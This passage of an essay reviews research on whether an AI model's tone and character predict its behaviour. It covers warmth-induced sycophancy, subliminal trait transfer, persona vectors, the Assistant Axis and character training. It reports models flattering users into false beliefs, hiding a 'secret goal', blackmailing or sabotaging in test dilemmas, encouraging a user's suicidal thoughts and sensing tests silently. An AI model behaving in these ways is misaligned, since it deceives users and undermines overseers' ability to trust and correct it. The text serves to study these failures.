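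Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day week with one of the four versions. Participants trusted the objective persona less than the model without instructions (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5) and found it less respectful. Their ratings of the hard persona did not differ significantly from those of the model without instructions. The topics were matters of opinion, so participants had little chance to notice that the hard persona would abandon a correct answer.

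The personas differed in both tone and agreement, so the low ratings may reflect a dislike of being contradicted. The table also does not show that warmth causes errors, because the hard persona had instructions to agree. Testing whether warmth does requires changing a model's tone without asking it to agree.

### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. They instructed GPT-4o to preserve all factual details while "using caring, personal language" and validating the user's feelings, according to the first version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

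The researchers fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the resulting models sounded warmer. The original and warm versions then answered the same questions in their own words.

| Subject of the questions | Rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
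| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| General trivia | 4.9 points |

The average rise was 7.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for any of the four subjects. In the main analysis, warmth training multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.5. A model with a 20% chance of getting a question wrong would have about a 28% chance after warmth training.

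The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

Tone can therefore be causally tied to behaviour, but here the warm model was less accurate, contrary to what most people would assume. Someone who took its sympathy as a sign of good advice would have been misled, and the gap in accuracy was largest when the user was sad.

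### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the rise in errors. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

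The most important check was to fine-tune three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). Their error rates rose by up to 3 points or fell by up to 13, depending on the model and the conditions. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

This shows that the style of the replies matters, but a cold style is not neutral. Suppose fine-tuning on these conversations adds 5 points to a model's error rate in any style, and learning to be direct removes 5 points. The cold model's error rate would then stay the same, and researchers would wrongly attribute to warmth the errors that fine-tuning had caused. To rule this out, they need a third version of each model, fine-tuned on the original replies.

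Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added that version. They used three models with about 8 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and fine-tuned them on nearly ten times as many conversations. These are the average losses in accuracy on the three factual tests that both studies used:

| Test | After training on the original replies | After training on warm replies |
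|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 7.0 points | 5.7 points |
| General trivia | 7.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Medicine | 5.0 points | 5.3 points |

On these averages, the warm style did no extra harm. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage came mainly from the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

This seriously challenges the earlier result, but differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. Fine-tuning did much more general damage in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Training on the original replies cut the DeepSeek model's mathematics score from 82% to 55%, and losses that large could hide a smaller effect of tone.

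The format of the questions may matter too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the medical and misconception tests, which give a model little room to soften an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found almost no loss on multiple-choice questions, except in the smallest model. Of the three tests Shi and colleagues used, only trivia allowed free-form answers. On that test, the warm style lowered Llama's and Qwen's scores by 4 points more than the original style did, but it lowered DeepSeek's by 9 points less.

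Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test could not have detected a large increase, because all three models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time before fine-tuning.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests. Warm training lowered scores for trivia and misconceptions by at most 3 points. But it lowered honesty by 9 to 23 points in all three models on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In every case, versions trained to match their tone to the subject scored higher on honesty than the warm versions. This experiment had no neutral version, and the better-scoring models had also been trained on firm replies to users who wanted agreement, so tone may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that warmth is harmless.

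Ibrahim and colleagues' result remains the best evidence on larger models, since Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only small ones. It is still uncertain how much of the 7.4-point rise came from warmth. Researchers could find out by fine-tuning the larger models on the original replies, then letting them answer in their own words.

### One training method or a general law

Even if warmth caused most of those errors, warm models are not necessarily worse in general. When Ibrahim and colleagues prompted three of the models to be warm instead of fine-tuning them, the losses were smaller and less consistent. Shi and colleagues ran a similar test, in which a warm prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62% but raised Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score from 39% to 65%. They suspect that the detailed prompt helped Llama reason. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about feelings and direct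 about facts, it lost only about 1 point in mathematics and got its best trivia score.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth and errors might go together. People who write warmly often avoid contradicting each other, so models may learn both habits from human text. People who rate models' replies may also reward warmth over correctness. In either case the link comes from the training examples, and a developer might weaken it by adding examples of warm disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues consider it an open question whether that would work.

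Such replies are at least easy to write. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, includes 50 pairs of replies to people seeking advice. Both replies in a pair have the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning, but one reaches the conclusion the facts support and the other just agrees with the user. An older automated scorer marked some warm replies as sycophantic when the *FIGS* judge did not. Studies that rely on such a scorer could find a link between warmth and sycophancy only because the scorer mistakes warmth for sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem in their main tests by checking whether answers were right.

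How much a user can learn from a warm tone depends on what they compare it with. If a familiar model suddenly becomes warmer after an update, the user has good reason to test its accuracy again. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality over concerns about sycophancy.

Tone is a much weaker guide for choosing between models from different companies. A capable warm model can make fewer errors than a less capable cold one, and the companies may have produced the tone in different ways. Researchers would have to compare many independently trained models to find out whether warmth predicts errors across companies, and neither of the fine-tuning studies did this.

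### A preference hidden in numbers

A model can also have a disposition that nobody could detect by reading what it writes. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Cloud's team kept only numbers and separators, but the student sometimes picked up the trait. When asked for its favourite animal, it might reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

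Owain Evans, whose team did the work, told Qureshi (2026) that in a version of the experiment that used owls, the preference passed on most strongly when teacher and student came from the same base model. Giving the teacher a liking for owls slightly changes which numbers it produces. A student with nearly the same network can reproduce those numbers by changing in a similar way, which partly recreates the liking. The numbers therefore carry information about the preference, but a person reading them would see nothing about owls.

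Companies often train cheaper models on text from larger ones. A company may remove every example that looks bad from that text and still pass on an unwanted trait.

Later work suggests that the effect is fragile, at least in open models. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the adapter they trained. A preference for cats transferred best with a small adapter and a preference for eagles with a larger one, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole network.

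The effect also depended on the standing instructions. One Qwen student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its replies about favourite animals when it had the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it had none. The rate before training was 9%.

However, the paper's title may be too broad. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI does not disclose how the service works, but Ibrahim and colleagues state that it trains the whole network. If it does, the effect can occur without an adapter.

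A tester can easily discover the student's preference by asking about animals, but other dispositions appear only in situations that a tester may not think to try. Evans described a model that his team had trained on ordinary recipes mixed with seafood recipes that contained something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but it suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question specified the maritime industry.

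Evans also reported that Claude gave a lower probability of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Each answer on its own would look like an honest forecast, so the researchers could detect the bias only by changing the company and comparing the answers.

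## The argument that a model's visible character holds its goals

One model can pass a liking for owls to another through lists of numbers, which is a hard case for anyone who judges a model by reading its text. The persona selection model gives a reason to think most dispositions are easier to see. On this view, post-training turns one of the base model's many characters into "the Assistant", whose traits then largely explain how the product behaves. A novelist uses an idea of a character to decide both how the character talks and what he does. If a language model works in a similar way, it makes sense to judge it by its character.

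### One cause for manner and action

Gall assumed that the outer shape of the skull matches the shape of the brain, which it doesn't. The persona selection model doesn't rely on a similar assumption, because a language model's manner and actions would have the same source. A network that represents the Assistant as considerate would use that representation both when it words a reply kindly and when it responds to a user who wants help stalking someone.

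The shared cause still has to affect both manner and actions strongly. If a trait correlates at 0.7 with both a model's manner and its actions, and nothing else connects manner to actions, the two correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If the developer also trains the manner to please customers, and the trait's correlation with manner falls to 0.2, the correlation between manner and actions falls to 0.14.

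Much of Marks and colleagues' evidence comes from how training on one behavior affects others. They expect each training example to make the Assistant more like someone who would write that reply. For instance, models trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

A made-up calculation shows how this could produce emergent misalignment. Say the network initially assigns a 98% chance to the Assistant being conscientious and a 2% chance to it being malicious. A conscientious programmer slips a security hole into someone's code 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one example of such code, the chance that the Assistant is malicious rises to 0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01), or just over 50%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer would have been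 about equally likely to write it, so the chance would have stayed at about 2%.

Researchers have found the same contrast in real models. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts were changed to ask for it. This would be hard to explain if models just copied the behaviour in their training data. However, Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning as only an update of such probabilities goes somewhat too far.

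A pleasant manner still isn't a sign of good character, because a network trained on thousands of novels can also simulate a charming swindler. Marks and colleagues describe how training could produce a mismatch between the two. A developer who wants a model to keep its standing instructions private could train it to say that it doesn't know them, or that it can't share them. Both replies can be equally polite, but the first is a lie, so they predict that training the model to give it would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. On their theory, training that seems to affect only what a model says can therefore change its character for the worse.

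### Persona vectors

If a shared cause exists, researchers should be able to find it inside the network and change it. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for directions in these lists, which are patterns that grow stronger as the text shows more of some property.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how to find the direction for a personality trait from only a description of it. Researchers average the model's activations when it displays the trait, then subtract the average when it doesn't. If the averages were (4, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 3), the result would be (3, 0, −1), though real lists have thousands of numbers. This difference is the persona vector. Steering means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. A positive multiple strengthens the trait, and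 a negative one suppresses it.

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 and found them for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, steering with these vectors caused the matching behaviour. Instructions, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning all moved the model along the same vectors. This supports the theory, because fine-tuning could have produced bad behaviour by some unrelated route.

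The "evil" vector also broke down into finer components for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Readers notice insults more easily than manipulation, so even a real internal trait may be only partly visible in the text.

### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched GPT-4o's activations for the cause of emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few active features out of 2.1 million. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, picked 1,000 that had become more active, and steered GPT-4o with each of them.

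Ten features controlled misbehaviour most strongly. The top one was most active on web text that quoted morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious or illegal suggestions in the style of a comically evil character. Weakening it in misaligned models suppressed misbehaviour. Adjusting one feature therefore changed manner and content together, as the persona selection model predicts.

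The feature also responded to a smaller share of bad fine-tuning examples than the model's behaviour did. When 5% of the examples were bad, the feature's activity rose substantially, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared once the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature therefore seems to give early warning, though if the model trained on 5% bad examples was harmless, the rise was a false alarm for that model.

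Across all the models in the study, the rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Wang and colleagues had selected the feature using many of the same models, which makes this result less impressive. They also acknowledge that the task was fairly easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could readily provoke it, and had a copy of the model from before a brief fine-tuning.

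*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides some new cases. In four open models, fine-tuning on misaligned examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering an aligned model with a single feature caused as many as 62% of its replies to be misaligned, and steering misaligned models the same way returned them almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text most closely linked to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

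The models' visible manner was a worse guide than the feature. In Wang and colleagues' study, models trained on subtly wrong advice misbehaved slightly more than those trained on obviously wrong advice, but gave fewer satirical or absurd answers. Someone watching for a villainous manner would therefore have worried more about the less harmful group. However, the difference in harm may partly reflect the scoring, which excluded absurd answers as incoherent.

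The character a user meets in chat can also improve while the model keeps a bad habit. Wang and colleagues took a model that had learned to write insecure code and retrained it on correct health advice. Its broad misalignment fell to 0.5%, but it still wrote insecure code more often than a copy retrained on secure code.

### The Assistant Axis

A model can also leave its usual character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the default assistant. The researchers subtracted the average across roles from the default assistant's average and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

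Steering a model along the Assistant direction changed who it claimed to be. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen 3 32B normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. The same direction also affected base models. When steered towards the Assistant, they more often completed "My job is to" with work such as a therapist's or consultant's, and less often with a religious purpose. Much of the Assistant therefore seems to come from human characters that the network learned about before post-training.

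Lu and colleagues then tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts harmful replies. They gave the model a role and an unrelated question, followed by a harmful request. The further its first reply lay from the Assistant end, the more often it complied with the request. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variance. The axis measures distance from the model's usual character, but not whether the new character is better or worse. The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon role led to more harmful replies.

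Models drifted along the axis without being told to play a role. In simulated conversations, requests for help with coding or writing kept them near the Assistant end, while talking with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

To prevent this, the researchers set a limit on how far the activations could move:

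h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 units of v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, this adjustment cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

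That is good evidence that some harmful behaviour depends on persona. But the harmful prompts in this test worked by giving the model a new persona, so they were the kind that a persona-based remedy was most likely to stop. The remedy would not correct a fault in the default character, such as flattering everyone, because an Assistant with that fault would already be at the safe end of the axis.

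All of these steering experiments also measured what models wrote in reply to prompts. They don't show that the same features determine what a model does with real tools during a long task, where Mythos 5's actions didn't match its answers.

### A secret goal from science fiction

If the Assistant draws on characters from books and websites, it may also borrow their goals. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the opening words of its private reasoning, "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". It reasoned that it could hide this goal by talking about general differences between assistants, then gave an ordinary, friendly answer.

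An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training rewarded that goal. They think the network was in effect completing a sentence about an AI with a secret, and filled in the best-known secret such an AI could have.

Their explanation is persuasive, mainly because the opening words presupposed a secret goal. A confession can therefore be as misleading as a denial. The sinister private reasoning came from the same stock of stories as the rest of the character, even though it looks like a glimpse behind a friendly manner. To test whether the goal was real, a researcher would have to give Claude tasks in which it could make more paperclips by serving the user less well, without hinting that it had a secret.

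The example also raises a concern for the persona selection model. If fictional AIs help shape the Assistant, it could become disposed to pursue a fictional AI's goal in situations that resemble the story. This is one reason Marks and colleagues want developers to add stories about admirable AIs to the training data.

### Whether anything lies behind the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. One extreme is the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, in which the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. Someone who understood the Assistant perfectly could then still be surprised by the model's behaviour. The other extreme is the "operating system" view, in which the network runs a simulation and has no more goals than the laws of physics do, and every goal belongs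 to a character inside the simulation.

Their intermediate view, the "router", is the hardest to reconcile with judging a model by its character. In their example, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. A developer trains it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would truthfully say he doesn't know. In the second case, the system as a whole would deceive people even though neither character is dishonest.

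A router could pursue a commercial goal in the same way. If training rewards keeping users in conversation, the network might learn to switch to whichever character each user finds most engaging. Each character could be sincere and have no wish to keep anyone talking. The goal would show only in the pattern of switching, which a user could not notice from one conversation.

Some observations count against the shoggoth, the idea that a network has its own agenda behind its visible character. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programmer's file. A network with its own agenda might have done something more purposeful.

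The Assistant's preferences also affect text outside its own turns. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the user's sentence. The task was a simple probability problem for heads and a program for poisoning a city's water for tails. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model was typically close to even.

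This might mean that the network itself has acquired preferences, or that the Assistant's traits carry over into every character the network simulates. Either way, the preferences match the Assistant's, which is mildly reassuring for people who judge a model by its character. It would be more worrying if the coin had been biased towards a task that the Assistant claims to dislike.

### Characters and superintelligence

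Sceptics doubt that personas will remain a good guide to AI systems far more capable than any person. Persona selection chooses among characters that the network can already simulate, and nobody has recorded the thoughts of a real superintelligence. Fiction has plenty of kind superintelligences, but people wrote them, so a network that learns from them learns how a person imagines such a mind.

Developers would therefore have to build the extra ability by other means, chiefly reinforcement learning, in which a network tries many solutions to a problem and training strengthens the parts that produced successful ones. Suppose its attempts at a mathematical proof range from the level of a good student to beyond that of any living mathematician. The parts that learned to imitate people will have contributed more to the weaker attempts, so rewarding the best attempts strengthens other parts. After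 enough of this training, the friendly character might have little to do with how the system makes decisions.

Defenders reply that training on proofs and programs mostly builds skill, which the system still learns to apply to whatever task a user sets. The character could still decide which tasks to accept, especially if developers alternate this training with more character training. Some defenders worry more about a character that was never good. If developers reward replies that sound virtuous, they may select a persona that performs virtue without caring about it. Such a persona might behave well until it has enough power to ignore people. Until then, its manner would match a good persona's, so nobody could tell the two apart by reading their conversations.

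There is little evidence yet on either side. Marks and colleagues report that the persona selection model did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they describe this as an intuitive impression. They also point out that networks can learn superhuman chess without human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a persona.

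### How far character training carries over

If a model's character governs its conduct, improving its character in one setting should improve its conduct in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of runs. The researchers then trained it further on different kinds of data.

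| Further training | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also gives ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the best evidence for the character view. In those conversations the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, yet the training changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test.

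In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fiction about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether a good character survives long training on mathematics or code.

These experiments also give some support to reading a model's values from its self-description. The experimental models that recalled the constitution better tended to blackmail less. However, the models had received different amounts and kinds of training on the constitution, and that training probably improved both their recall and their behavior. The link may not hold for a model that learned to recite the document in some other way.

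Even after this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in these tests. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the Claude persona. A user who asks about Claude's values may therefore get an accurate description of a persona that the model has only partly adopted.

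Good behaviour can also be a shallow sign. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Judged by the blackmail test alone, the two models would have seemed about equally safe.

The same training examples can even lead models to different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about the values their developer intended them to have, then trained them all on the same examples of good behaviour. Models trained on different documents could learn different values from those examples.

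In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written from inside Anthropic in December 2026, Lindsey (2026) is less hopeful, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which included both kinds of outcome, but it means that a developer can't assume a character trait seen in conversation will appear elsewhere. By May, Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, and in July Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

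### Activations as a new kind of sign

Researchers increasingly want evidence beyond a model's words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more. The model's internal activations are closer to the cause of its behaviour than its tone is, but they are still a proxy for values, because a researcher has to decide what each pattern means and then show that it predicts behaviour.

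Naming a pattern inside a model carries some of the same risks as naming a phrenological organ. Wang and colleagues based the name "toxic persona" on extreme examples, as Gall did with his organs, but they could test the name with steering experiments. It was only roughly right. Strengthening the feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase errors.

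The tools may also make some findings more likely than others. Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which people search where it is easiest to look. Patterns that a network learned from human text may be easier for people to interpret than patterns it learned in post-training. Researchers would then mostly find familiar characters, even if something less familiar also influenced the model. In one study, fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model, but that figure covers only what the tool could detect.

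Researchers also disagree about the tools. Many use sparse autoencoders to separate unrelated concepts that they believe networks pack into the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the standard evidence for this packing, and that researchers can understand most neurons directly. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, some of the features researchers now study may come more from the autoencoder than from the model.

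*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method that describes a model's activations in plain English. One copy of the model learns to turn activations into a description, and another learns to rebuild the activations from that description. The more closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, the more information the description must contain. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so.

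This training does not directly reward a description for being true, and a fluent paragraph about what a model is thinking is very easy to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. They also found that AI agents with the tool did better than agents without it at investigating a model with deliberately planted misbehaviour.

Developers can alter an internal sign too, sometimes as a side effect of making a model safer. If they limit a model's movement along the Assistant Axis, its position after the correction always looks acceptable, even in a conversation that would otherwise have pushed it far away. To detect such a conversation, they have to record the position before the correction.
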